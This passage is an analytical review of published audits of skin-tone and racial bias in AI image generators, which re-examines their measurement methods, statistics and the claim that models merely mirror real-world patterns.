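The swatches can't explain everything, because the race labels also conflict with the skin tones of individual faces. DeepFace gave only 65 of Gemini's faces a label other than white, while 245 were type IV or darker, so at least 180 of those darker faces were labelled white. Some may be tanned or warmly lit white people. But DeepFace labelled no one in Gemini's pictures as Black, although 33 of the faces were type V or VI, which looks more like a labelling error.

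With GPT Image 1.5, the two measures disagree in the opposite direction. DeepFace labelled 38 faces Black, but only 4 pictures measured type IV or darker, so at least 34 of the people labelled Black measured as types I to III. Some Black people do have light skin, but it would be surprising if they made up about nine tenths of the group.

The colour correction probably made the GPT faces too light. Their mean Monk scores are around 3.5, and a mean below 4 requires a good number of scores of 3 or less. Those swatches have an L* above 90, which is lighter than skin normally measures in a photograph. For "a human being", a set with half its faces at Monk 2 and half at Monk 5 would have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, almost exactly the published figures. If the scores were split that way, the model would rarely have produced a face with the average skin tone.

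The main finding, that GPT Image 1.5 rarely shows darker skin, probably holds despite the correction. The correction would have had to lighten a great many faces to leave only 4 darker pictures in a varied set of 1,600, and DeepFace, which Balestrio ran separately from the swatch matching, also labelled 97 percent of the faces white. I wouldn't quote 0.25 percent as the model's exact rate of darker skin, though. The finding that Gemini's pictures are 96 percent white is weaker, because the measured skin tones contradict many of the labels it is based on. Balestrio has published the images and code, so anyone can measure the skin again without the correction.

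### PERLA scores that run backwards

GPT's mean PERLA scores were between 8.75 and 9.05. These are light scores because Balestrio numbers the palette from dark to light. The published palette is numbered from light to dark, and its swatch 9 is a very dark brown with an L* of 23.

If the audit uses the same eleven colours in reverse order, subtracting each score from 12 restores the standard direction:

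| Prompt | GPT, as published | GPT, standard direction | Gemini, as published | Gemini, standard direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human being | 9.05 | 2.95 | 8.68 | 3.32 |
| A person | 8.90 | 3.10 | 7.82 | 4.18 |
| An individual | 8.75 | 3.25 | 8.05 | 3.95 |
| Someone | 8.91 | 3.09 | 8.51 | 3.49 |

The comparison between the two models is valid because both sets of scores run in the same direction. But someone who collected PERLA scores from several audits would conclude that GPT Image 1.5 draws very dark-skinned people and that Gemini draws lighter ones, the reverse of what Balestrio found.

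### Women, make-up and the difference between models

Balestrio reports that women had darker skin than men in these pictures and partly attributes this to make-up. That is plausible for individual pictures, but the two models also generated very different numbers of women, which alone would create a gap.

Gemini drew 1,499 of the 1,969 women, and GPT drew 1,130 of the 1,231 men, so comparing all the women with all the men mostly compares Gemini with GPT. Gemini's faces were darker, with a mean Monk score of 4.56 across the four prompts, compared with 3.57 for GPT. Even if women and men had exactly the same skin tone within each model, the women would average 4.3 and the men 3.7, a gap of about 0.7 points without any effect from make-up.

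Comparing GPT's results across prompts gives a rough test of whether it drew women with darker skin than men. The prompts that produced more women did not have higher skin-tone scores. "Someone" gave 72.5 percent women and the lightest mean score, 3.42, while "a human being" gave 0.8 percent women and a mean of 3.50. "An individual" gave 8 percent women and the darkest mean, 3.85.

Gemini's results fit the claim better. The two prompts that produced the fewest women, 86.5 and 89.8 percent, have mean skin tones of 4.16 and 4.46, while "a person", with 99 percent women, has a mean of 5.14. But "someone", with 99.5 percent women, has a mean of only 4.49, which is 0.65 points below "a person", so something other than sex is shifting the tone.

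Comparing women and men generated by one model from one prompt would directly test whether women are shown with darker skin. GPT's pictures of "a person" suit this test because they include about 145 women and 255 men. Until someone does this, the evidence linking women to darker skin is mostly a difference between two companies' products.

### Skin diseases and the exception of Adobe Firefly

In July 2025, Lucie Joerg of Albany Medical College and her colleagues published an audit of AI-generated images of 20 common skin conditions. According to Patient Care's *AI-Generated Dermatologic Images Show Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Underrepresent Skin of Color*, they made 4,000 images in June and July 2024 with Adobe Firefly, ChatGPT-4o, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Each prompt was "Generate a photo of a person with" followed by the name of the condition. Two raters scored the skin by Fitzpatrick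 type, and the team compared each model's share of dark skin with US census data.

| Model | Dark skin | Differs from the census figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 38.1% | No (P = .572) |
| Stable Diffusion | 8.7% | Yes (P < .001) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.0% | Yes (P < .001) |
| Midjourney | 3.9% | Yes (P < .001) |

OpenAI did not release 4o image generation until March 2025, and in mid-2024 ChatGPT passed image requests to DALL-E 3. The 6.0 percent figure therefore describes the same model as the psoriasis audit, which found one picture in 96 at point 6 or above. The newer audit is the better guide to how DALL-E 3 depicted patients because it covers 20 diseases rather than one.

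The overall share of dark skin was 10.2 percent, but the four models' shares average 14.2 percent. Either the models made different numbers of pictures or one of the published numbers is wrong. In the first case, if the other three models made equal numbers, Firefly would have made about 500 of the 4,000 pictures. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between models, but 10.2 percent is a poor summary either way, because it averages one model near 40 percent with three below 10.

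The census match is more doubtful. The census records race, not skin type, so the researchers needed some rule to convert one into the other. The census share of dark skin they used can be estimated from their chi-square value for Firefly, 0.320. With two categories, chi-square equals *n* × *d*² ÷ (*p* × (1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of pictures, *p* is the census share of dark skin and *d* is the gap between Firefly's share and *p*. For 1,000 pictures, *d* is about 0.9 percentage points, so the census share was either about 37 or about 39 percent. The result is nearly the same for 500 pictures. That is near the share of Americans whom the census doesn't count as white, so the researchers probably treated all of those people as dark-skinned.

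Whether 38 percent is a fair target depends on whether Fitzpatrick type IV counts as dark. Consultant Live's *Poor Diagnostic Accuracy, Limited Diversity Observed in AI-Generated Dermatologic Images* defines dark skin as "Fitzpatrick type >IV", which read literally means only types V and VI, the brown and black types. On that reading, 38 percent is far above estimates from US surveys, and Firefly drew nearly twice as much dark skin as it should have. Only 20.8 percent of people in the unweighted ANES sample are at Massey-Martin 6 or above, even though the sample has extra Black and Hispanic respondents. If type IV also counts as dark, the target looks more reasonable and Firefly matched the population, since 39.7 percent of the same sample is at point 4 or above.

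The other three models, at 3.9 to 8.7 percent, are below the ANES share at point 6 and far below the share at point 4. Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT are in range only when compared with the lower estimate from the 2024 General Social Survey, 7.5 percent.

### Why Firefly's pictures differed

Firefly probably showed more dark skin because Adobe had designed it to vary the people it draws. On a slide about bias, Adobe (2024) listed more variety "during prompt inference", when the model processes a request, and "customized debiasing strategies for different regions". Joerg and her colleagues work at hospitals in New York State, so a regional strategy would have steered their pictures towards the US population. The same prompt sent from Oslo or Accra might produce a very different share of people with dark skin.

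Three months before the audit, Albergotti (2024) reported in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* that Firefly made historically inaccurate racial depictions like those that had led Google to suspend Gemini's image tool. His example was a prompt for German soldiers in 1945. His report is consistent with the audit, because a product that adds variety to every request would do well on images of patients with acne but depict the soldiers of a particular army inaccurately.

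*Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, an audit of Firefly, Meta Imagine, Midjourney and Bing's image generator, found a similar pattern for sex. Firefly and Meta Imagine drew both women and men as patients with prostate cancer and with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. They appear to vary patients' sex without regard to the disease. Across the four products, the audit also found White people over-represented in every disease tested, so Firefly's 38 percent may hold only for Joerg's prompt, month and location.

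Firefly's images varied in skin tone, but almost none were medically accurate. Two dermatology residents, who did not know which disease each picture was meant to show, reviewed 200 randomly chosen images. They judged 22.5 percent of Stable Diffusion's pictures accurate, 22 percent of ChatGPT's, 12.2 percent of Midjourney's and 0.94 percent of Firefly's. Firefly may have drawn a person and ignored most of the request.

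### Figures from the developers

OpenAI and Google have both measured skin tone in images from their own models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL-E 3 with 4o image generation, the model that replaced it in ChatGPT. OpenAI used prompts that don't specify appearance, such as "a happy person", "a doctor" or three construction workers, and ran each one 20 times. Software then sorted the people in the images into four skin-tone classes, from light to very dark.

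Google published similar figures in 2024 for Imagen 2 and Imagen 3. A classifier gave each person a perceived Monk score, and Google grouped the scores as 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 and 9–10. Google ran one test with generic prompts about people and another with 100 pictures for each of 140 professions.

| Model | Prompts | Lightest class | Second | Third | Darkest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | One person | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
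| 4o image generation | One person | 59% | 29% | 12% | 0% |
| DALL-E 3 | Groups | 88% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| 4o image generation | Groups | 62% | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Imagen 2 | Generic | 69.2% | 21.9% | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| Imagen 3 | Generic | 63.6% | 18.1% | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| Imagen 2 | Professions | 71% | 24% | 5% | 0% |
| Imagen 3 | Professions | 59% | 27% | 13% | 0.3% |

OpenAI's and Google's newer models generated more dark skin than the ones they replaced, but hardly any of it was very dark. The figures for 4o image generation and Imagen 3's images of professions are almost identical. That could be a coincidence, since OpenAI doesn't state in these tables which points on a scale its four classes cover.

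Google's classifier put 13 to 18 percent of the people in Imagen 3's images at Monk 7 or above, which falls between two estimates for the US population. Monk 7 is roughly comparable to Massey-Martin 6 because their swatches have the same lightness, an L* of 42. The unweighted ANES share from Massey-Martin 6 up is 20.8 percent, and the General Social Survey share over about the same range is 7.5 percent. The comparison is loose because the classifier's scores don't follow the swatches. It gave most people a score of 1 to 3, which few faces would get from matching pixels to those very pale colours.

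OpenAI prefers two other measures to the class shares. One is the proportion of prompts for which the 20 pictures include more than one class. For pictures of one person, it rose from 61 percent with DALL-E 3 to 96 percent with 4o image generation, and OpenAI concluded that the vast majority of prompts gave a diverse set of skin tones. That reading is generous, because a model that drew light skin 85 percent of the time on every prompt, and a medium tone otherwise, would also score 96 percent. Its chance of drawing 20 light pictures in a row is 4 percent.

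The measure is more informative about DALL-E 3. If every prompt had produced 90 percent light skin, about 88 percent of prompts would have shown more than one class. Only 61 percent did, which means that many prompts produced almost only light skin, while a smaller number produced most of the medium tones.

OpenAI's other measure is Shannon entropy, which is 0 when all the pictures fall in one class and 1 when they are spread evenly over the classes. For 4o image generation and single people it was 0.50, while the overall split of 59, 29 and 12 percent has an entropy of 0.67. The figure of 0.50 appears to be an average over prompts. If so, some prompts lean lighter than the overall split and others darker. Having only 20 pictures per prompt also lowers the average, but only by about 0.04. For group pictures the reported entropy is closer to that of the overall split, at 0.61 against 0.67,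 so more of the variety appears within each prompt.

OpenAI's software labelled 19 percent of the people drawn by 4o image generation as Black, but put only 12 percent in the dark skin class and none in the very dark class. It must therefore have classed more than a third of the people it labelled Black as having light or medium skin.

More recent documents from both companies contain no skin-tone figures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) cover how often harmful pictures get past the filters, as well as the risks of deepfakes and of help with biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) report how people ranked the pictures against those of competing models and describe safety testing in general terms.

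OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it planned to add more diverse examples to the model's training in the following months. The closest thing to a follow-up is Balestrio's test of GPT Image 1.5, which suggests that the images became less diverse. OpenAI had classed 67 percent of the people in 4o image generation's single-person images as white and 59 percent as light-skinned. Balestrio's software labelled 97 percent of GPT Image 1.5's people white and put 92 percent in the two lightest Fitzpatrick types.

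The two tests differ in too many ways to show that the newer model is worse. Balestrio's prompts contained no professions or moods, his colour correction probably lightened the skin, and he used the model through a programming interface. OpenAI describes 4o image generation as part of ChatGPT, where a chat model handles the user's request first and may add details. An auditor could separate some of these causes by sending the same prompts to the same model through both ChatGPT and the programming interface, then measuring both sets of pictures with the same software.

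## Which prompts produce lighter or darker skin

A model can draw darker skin as often as it occurs in the population and still draw it mostly for low-status prompts. Suppose two models each make 100 pictures of lawyers and 100 of cleaners:

| | Darker-skinned lawyers | Darker-skinned cleaners | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Model B | 2 | 38 | 20% |

An audit that pooled the 200 pictures would give both models the same result. Only a comparison between the two prompts separates them.

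Nizam and Davis used Realistic Vision 5.1, a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion, to make 50 pictures for each of 30 jobs, and grouped the jobs by prestige. Fitzpatrick types V and VI made up under 2 percent of the pictures for the ten high-status jobs, 18 percent for the middle ten and over 48 percent for the ten low-status jobs. The average is about 23 percent, close to the 20.8 percent of the unweighted ANES sample at Massey-Martin 6 or above, so someone who saw only the average might call the model representative.

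### The same job with a high or a low income

Jobs differ in many ways besides status, so a better-controlled test keeps the job fixed and changes one phrase in the prompt. Maurya, Shukla and Panat did this for 210 occupations in *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (2026). They took the jobs from an international classification and replaced some titles with local ones, such as "boda boda driver" for an East African motorcycle taxi driver. Each prompt asked for an ID-style portrait of someone with that job "from a high income family" or from a low-income one. A stricter version also asked for no make-up, a neutral expression and a plain background.

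Three commercial generators each made one picture per prompt. Removing a few failures left just over 2,500 portraits. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images as input, gave each portrait a Monk score.

| Generator | Mean Monk score, high income | Mean Monk score, low income | Gap | Cohen's d | Monk 6 or darker, high income | Monk 6 or darker, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
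| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 | 1.82 | 2.1% | 40.3% |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 8.6% | 35.0% |

Cohen's d is the gap divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If the scores are roughly normal, a d of 1.82 means a random low-income portrait shows darker skin than a random high-income one about 90 percent of the time. With Grok's d of 0.70, this happens about 69 percent of the time. All three gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

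The choice of measure changes which model looks worse. Between high-income and low-income families, Gemini's average skin tone shifted about twice as far as Grok's, but its share of faces at Monk 6 or darker rose by only 16 percentage points, compared with 26 for Grok. Gemini drew people from high-income families so pale that, even after the larger shift, most of its low-income faces were still lighter than Monk 6. Grok looks even better on Cohen's d than on the averages, because its scores vary more within each group.

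The stricter prompts reduced the gap only a little, from 1.65 to 1.43 points for Gemini, from 1.69 to 1.52 for GPT-5 Image Mini and from 0.95 to 0.64 for Grok. The intervals for all three reductions include zero. Scenery and make-up therefore explain at most a small part of the gap.

Maurya and colleagues also ranked the occupations by skin tone. The ten lightest, which included pharmacists and data scientists, averaged 3.36, and the ten darkest, which included herdsmen and auto rickshaw drivers, averaged 5.25. This 1.89-point gap is much weaker evidence than the income result because each job has only 12 portraits. By a rough calculation from the published variances, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.2 points between the ten lightest and ten darkest of 210 jobs, even if occupation had no effect on skin tone. The study reports the largest occupational gap for Grok, at 2.90 points,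 but with four portraits per job, chance alone would produce about 2.4. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the junior plumber, which was among the lightest occupations for all three generators.

### A vision-language model as the rater

GPT-5 mini is a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in text. Maurya and colleagues chose it after testing three such models on the public Monk Skin Tone Examples, 1,515 photographs of 19 people whose Monk scores are known. They gave each model every photograph beside the Monk scale and asked for a score from 1 to 10, repeating the whole test three times.

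For comparison, they recruited people through QR codes posted in a Munich university library and a nearby university building. About 210 people started the survey, and the 60 who finished each rated 108 photographs.

| Rater | Average error in Monk points | Exact score | Correct broad group (1–3, 4–6 or 7–10) | Kappa for the broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 35% | 81% | .71 |
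| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 27% | 79% | .69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 19% | 71% | .57 |
| Best person | 1.20 | 37% | 72% | .60 |
| All 60 people | 1.46 | 26% | 59% | .34 |
| Worst person | 1.60 | 19% | 52% | .20 |

GPT-5 mini beat the best person on three of the four measures reported by Maurya and colleagues, but the best person gave the exact score slightly more often. The paper says the model won on all four. The error is hard to see because the paper gives the number of exact matches rather than the share.

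The 60 people were also easy to beat, because they had no training and many probably rated the photographs on a phone. Matias and colleagues found that trained annotators gave the same Monk score 38.8 percent of the time, so GPT-5 mini is probably about as good as one trained annotator. The model may also have had an advantage, because Google released the photographs in 2023 and OpenAI could have trained it on them.

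Random errors would not create gaps of 0.8 to 1.6 points, even though the average error is 0.93 points. They would widen the spread of scores in both groups without changing the difference between the averages, so the true Cohen's d would be larger than the published one.

The published variances suggest that GPT-5 mini's random errors were smaller on these portraits than in the test, though. Random errors as large as those in the test would have given its scores a standard deviation of at least 1.2 points, even for a set of identical faces. For GPT-5 Image Mini's high-income portraits under the stricter prompts, the standard deviation was 0.75. Either clean ID-style portraits are easier to rate than varied photographs, or GPT-5 mini gives similar-looking portraits the same score and repeats the same mistake, which rating more pictures would not remove.

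Shared mistakes can depend on skin tone. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested four vision-language models on 120 examples of each Fitzpatrick type. Qwen classified 95 percent of the type V faces as type III, and Phi did so for 91 percent. Gemini was within one type for 95.8 percent of the type V faces. An auditor using Qwen or Phi would miss most of the darker faces, so any link between darker skin and poverty would nearly disappear from the results.

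Lu tested five open vision-language models on TrueSkin, a set of mostly AI-generated images. The models chose the right one of six tones for 40 to 49 percent of the images, compared with 25 percent for a program that used ITA. When the models were wrong, they more often chose a tone that was too light. Lu counted the answer "Black" as dark skin and "Caucasian" as light skin, so part of the models' accuracy may come from recognising race.

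The most serious risk for a study of income is that the rater responds to signs of poverty. GPT-5 mini rated the whole portrait, including clothes and hair, so it could have scored the same skin as darker when the clothes looked worn. People make similar mistakes. In Garcia and Abascal's experiment, a Hispanic name led about a quarter of raters to score a face one tone darker, an average shift of about a quarter of a point. An effect of that size in GPT-5 mini would explain only about a sixth of the gap for Gemini and a third of the gap for Grok.

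Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the rater on photographs of real people and then used it on generated portraits. They published the portraits, so another team could crop them to the face, have people rate a sample, and compute L* from the pixels.

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri measured darker skin in Gemini's images than in GPT Image 1.5's. Maurya and colleagues found the reverse when they compared Gemini with GPT-5 Image Mini, with average scores of about 3.7 for Gemini and 4.3 for GPT-5 Image Mini. The two studies used different OpenAI models and different prompts, and one measured colour-corrected pixels while the other used a vision-language model. The published figures don't show which of these differences caused the reversal.

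### Darker skin in newer versions of Stable Diffusion

Wilson and colleagues avoided the rating problem by computing lightness and hue from the pixels. They found that Stable Diffusion XL generated darker and yellower skin for people with stigmatised identities than version 1.5 did. Average L* fell from 66.5 in version 1.5 to 57.5 in XL, a 13.53 percent drop, and the hue angle rose from 42 to 52 degrees.

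Darker skin might look like progress, but the results for separate groups of prompts are less encouraging:

| Prompt or group of prompts | L*, version 1.5 | L*, XL | Change | Average ΔE, version 1.5 | Average ΔE, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 66.8 | 58.3 | −8.5 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Disability | 69.7 | 61.0 | −8.7 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Disease | 66.5 | 59.1 | −7.5 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Religion | 66.6 | 55.5 | −11.2 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
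| Ethnicity | 62.2 | 48.9 | −13.3 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Working class or poor | 61.2 | 38.1 | −23.2 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Pictures of disabled or ill people darkened about as much as pictures of "a person", so the shift was not specific to them. Pictures for ethnic identities darkened more, and pictures of poor people darkened almost three times as much as pictures of "a person". A model that adds dark skin mainly when the prompt mentions poverty strengthens the stereotype linking the two, however its overall average skin tone changes.

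Skin tones also varied about 30 percent less in XL than in earlier versions, according to the paper's summary. The ΔE columns show the average distance between each picture's skin colour and the average for its prompt. In version 1.5, about 31 percent of the pictures of stigmatised people were within a ΔE of 5 of that average, close enough for the tones to look very similar, compared with about 67 percent in XL. The spread in lightness in XL was also 19 to 32 percent narrower than in three collections of real face photographs.

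The paper presents the darker, less red skin as a growing association between stigma and skin tones that attract discrimination, but the evidence for this broader claim is weaker. In XL, the average L* for all 93 identities was 57.4, less than a point below the average for "a person". Skin in the disability, disease, sexuality and physical-traits groups was lighter than for "a person", and also redder, which doesn't fit the argument that yellower skin marks stigma. The evidence is strongest for poverty and ethnicity, but the poverty result comes from a single prompt with 50 pictures.

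Wilson and colleagues also report that versions 2.1 and XL produced images of multiracial people with dark skin. They interpret this as hypodescent, the practice of assigning people of mixed descent to their lower-status group. Their criterion is an L* of 60 or less. The prompt "a person" also gives a value below that cut-off in both versions, so the cut-off alone doesn't show that the models treat multiracial people differently.

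### Jobs, places and surnames

The 2026 audit from the University of Virginia bases its method on US anti-discrimination law. Courts accept neutral facts that correlate with race, such as a neighbourhood or a surname, as evidence of discrimination when nobody has stated a racial motive. Mucher and colleagues wrote prompts using 50 jobs, 50 places and 50 surnames as proxies of this kind. A prompt such as "a person from Baltimore" doesn't mention race, but census figures provide an expected racial make-up.

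They measured the mismatch with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the pictures and its share in the census. Suppose a model's pictures are 80 percent white, 5 percent Black, 10 percent Asian and 5 percent Hispanic, and the census shares are 60, 13, 7 and 20 percent. The differences of 20, 8, 3 and 15 points add up to 46, so the distance is 0.23, meaning 23 percent of the pictures would have to change category to match the census.

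The average distance was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. All three models generated too few people the classifier labelled Black. Imagen fell short of the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5 percent, and its largest shortfalls were for places and surnames where more than 40 percent of people are Black.

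Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo matched the census worst of the three models, partly because it generated too many Asian people, for example as chief executives and actors. It also generated the darkest and most varied skin. Its average L* for people labelled Black was 31.5, compared with 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen.

This audit is the only one of the four that found no clear link between skin tone and pay. In Flux's job pictures of people labelled Black, the link between lighter skin and higher median earnings was not statistically significant. Pictures of some lower-paid jobs that people associate with women, such as nail technician and nursing assistant, showed some of the lighter skin tones.

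This doesn't contradict the income experiment, because the two tests measured different things. Mucher and colleagues looked only at people whom Gemini had labelled Black, and Gemini probably based that label partly on skin tone. The lightest-skinned people may therefore have received another label, which would narrow the range of tones in which a link could appear. A model could also show Black people mostly in low-paid jobs without any link between skin tone and pay among them.

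The audit also used face-recognition software to measure how similar the faces were to one another. Imagen's darkest faces, those with an L* below 40, had an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for faces with an L* from 40 to 55. Imagen drew only 40 such dark faces in its 15,000 pictures, so a few prompts that gave near-identical people could produce much of that difference. The University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias* is a public tool that runs the same 15,000-picture test on any model hosted on Replicate.

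### Composite faces

Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, wanted people with no statistical training to see these patterns. They gave Stable Diffusion XL 40 short prompts such as "a doctor" and "a felon", and made many portraits for each. Software discarded side views and tilted heads, then rotated and scaled the remaining faces so that the eyes lined up. For each prompt, they took the median colour at every point across the portraits, which gave one blurred composite face. They then matched each composite's skin to the nearest Monk swatch.

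| Group of labels | Number of labels | Lightest score | Darkest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 17 | 5 (doctor, pharmacist, receptionist, software engineer) | 7 (astronaut, elite) | 5.9 |
| Blue-collar | 6 | 6 (construction worker, farmer, janitor, security guard) | 8 (street vendor) | 6.5 |
| Benevolent | 5 | 5 (social worker) | 8 (activist) | 6.6 |
| Marginalised | 6 | 7 (orphan, welfare recipient) | 9 (deportee) | 7.8 |
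| Criminal | 6 | 8 (drug dealer, felon, gang member, inmate, prisoner) | 9 (convict) | 8.2 |

Differences between the five groups accounted for 59 percent of the variation in scores. The contrast was between prompts about poverty or crime and all the others. Prompts for a janitor, a farmer and a construction worker all scored 6, the same as those for a lawyer, a judge and a banker.

A composite shows only the middle of the distribution. If 51 of 100 portraits show light skin and 49 dark, the composite face is light, and it would look much the same if 95 were light. Two labels with very different shares of dark skin can therefore get the same score. The wide gap between Monk swatches 5 and 6 adds to this problem.

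Emotion software also detected more anger in the darker composites. The composites for the criminal labels are the darkest and among those rated angriest, so the correlation may come from how the model draws prisoners. The software could also be more likely to detect anger in a dark face.

In a survey of 291 US adults, people who saw the composites detected the skin-tone and gender patterns about as well as people who saw a data table. They spent 56 seconds looking, compared with 83 seconds for people who saw the table. Ding and colleagues warn that composites without an explanation could reinforce the stereotypes they illustrate.

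### Where the studies agree

| Study | Generators | Contrast | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurya and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GPT-5 Image Mini, Grok 2 Image | High or low income, same job | Monk score from a vision-language model | Low-income portraits 0.8 to 1.6 points darker |
| Wilson and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL | 93 stigmatised identities and "a person" | L*, hue and ΔE | In XL, poor people about 20 L* points darker than "a person" |
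| Mucher and colleagues | Flux Schnell, Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Jobs, places and surnames | Race labels and L* | No significant link with pay among people labelled Black in Flux's pictures |
| Ding and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | 40 social labels | Monk score of a composite face | Criminal labels about 2 points darker than white-collar ones |

Words for poverty produced darker skin in all three studies that tested them, although the studies used very different models and measures. A single measurement flaw is unlikely to explain all three results. Clothing might have influenced GPT-5 mini's judgements, but the pixel measurements did not depend on judgement. Dim scenes might have lowered L*, but Wilson and colleagues asked for daylight and a neutral background in every prompt.

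The evidence on manual jobs is mixed. Nizam and Davis found a very large difference between high-status and low-status jobs in Realistic Vision. But in Stable Diffusion XL, Wilson and colleagues' prompts about manual and service work gave slightly lighter skin than "a person", and most blue-collar composites matched the lawyers'. The two studies used different models and different prompts, and "working in a manual industry" is vaguer than "janitor". The composites may also hide a real difference between jobs. Nizam and Davis found that SDXL Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, was much closer to an even spread of light, medium and dark skin for low-status jobs than for high-status ones.

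If a model draws almost everyone with light skin, an audit can find little association between prompt and skin tone. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew more Latino people in low-income roles than in high-income ones. Flux-1 drew mostly white people in both, so it showed little racial difference between them, which an auditor could mistake for fairness.

A given Monk score does not describe the same tone across these studies. The doctor's score of 5 is one of the lightest in the composite study, while 5.13 is the darkest average in the income study. Matching pixels to swatches rarely gives the lightest scores, while GPT-5 mini gave many scores of 3. The gaps within each study are meaningful, but comparing scores between studies is not a valid way to rank the generators.

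Details unrelated to status can also shift skin tone. Lu asked Flux.1-dev for people with pale skin and got them in 49 of 200 pictures. When the prompt also mentioned snow or night, 33 of 40 pictures showed pale skin. Mentioning braided hair tended to darken the skin, even when the prompt said "pale". A prompt that puts a poor person in braids or a rich person on a ski slope would therefore mix the effect of status with that of hairstyle or setting.

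### The objection that models mirror reality

Darker-skinned people are poorer on average in many countries, and Black people are overrepresented in United States prisons. A defender of these models can argue that they have simply learned these patterns, and that a model that didn't associate skin tone with status would be less accurate.

The argument is strong for some prompts. Auto rickshaw drivers mostly work in South Asia and boda boda riders in East Africa, so darker skin is accurate for those job titles, and they are a poor test of whether a model links dark skin with low status. "A poor person" is harder to judge because the prompt names no country. Most of the world's poorest people live in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, so the argument is stronger when the images are compared with poor people worldwide than with poor people in the US.

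The size of the associations is much harder to defend. GPT-5 mini scored none of Gemini's roughly 420 portraits of people from high-income families at 6 or darker. Those prompts included the African and Asian job titles, so Gemini drew even boda boda drivers with lighter skin when the family was rich. With none in 420, the true share of faces that dark is probably below about 0.7 percent, which does not match the wealthy families of India, Uganda or the United States.

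Real people's pay also varies far more than skin tone can predict. Hersch (2024) estimated that among US immigrants, skin three steps darker on the scale goes with wages about a tenth lower, which is small next to the gap between a cleaner's pay and a surgeon's. An immigrant's high pay would therefore be weak evidence of their skin tone. In GPT-5 Image Mini's portraits, by contrast, the income wording alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in Monk scores.

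The convict's composite fails a similar check. Its score of 9 means an L* of about 21, and because the composite is a median, around half the portraits must have been about that dark. In the ANES sample, at most a third of Black respondents were at Massey-Martin 8 to 10, where the swatches have an L* of 30 or less. So the typical convict in these pictures would be too dark even if every prisoner in the United States were Black. Dim prison lighting may have lowered the pixel values, but viewers of the composite still see a face that dark.

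Prison figures are also a questionable target. Nizam and Davis chose not to use arrest and poverty statistics to set the target skin tones for their crime and poverty prompts, because these data reflect systemic factors such as policing patterns. They used an equal share of each Fitzpatrick type instead, and acknowledge that any target, including this one, is a value judgement.

Mucher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to jobs. They ask whether a model should reproduce the actual share of US lawyers who are Black, which is five percent, or show a more equal future. They do not recommend demographic accuracy as the benchmark, because accurate pictures can still reinforce stereotypes. They also cite an experiment in which biased AI-generated images increased viewers' implicit bias.

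An auditor could test the objection directly by naming a country in the prompts, such as "a wealthy Brazilian" and "a poor Brazilian", and having raters score the pictures on the PERLA palette. The AmericasBarometer records both skin tone and household income, so the auditor could compare the difference in skin tone between the two sets of pictures with the difference between rich and poor Brazilians. None of these studies made that comparison.
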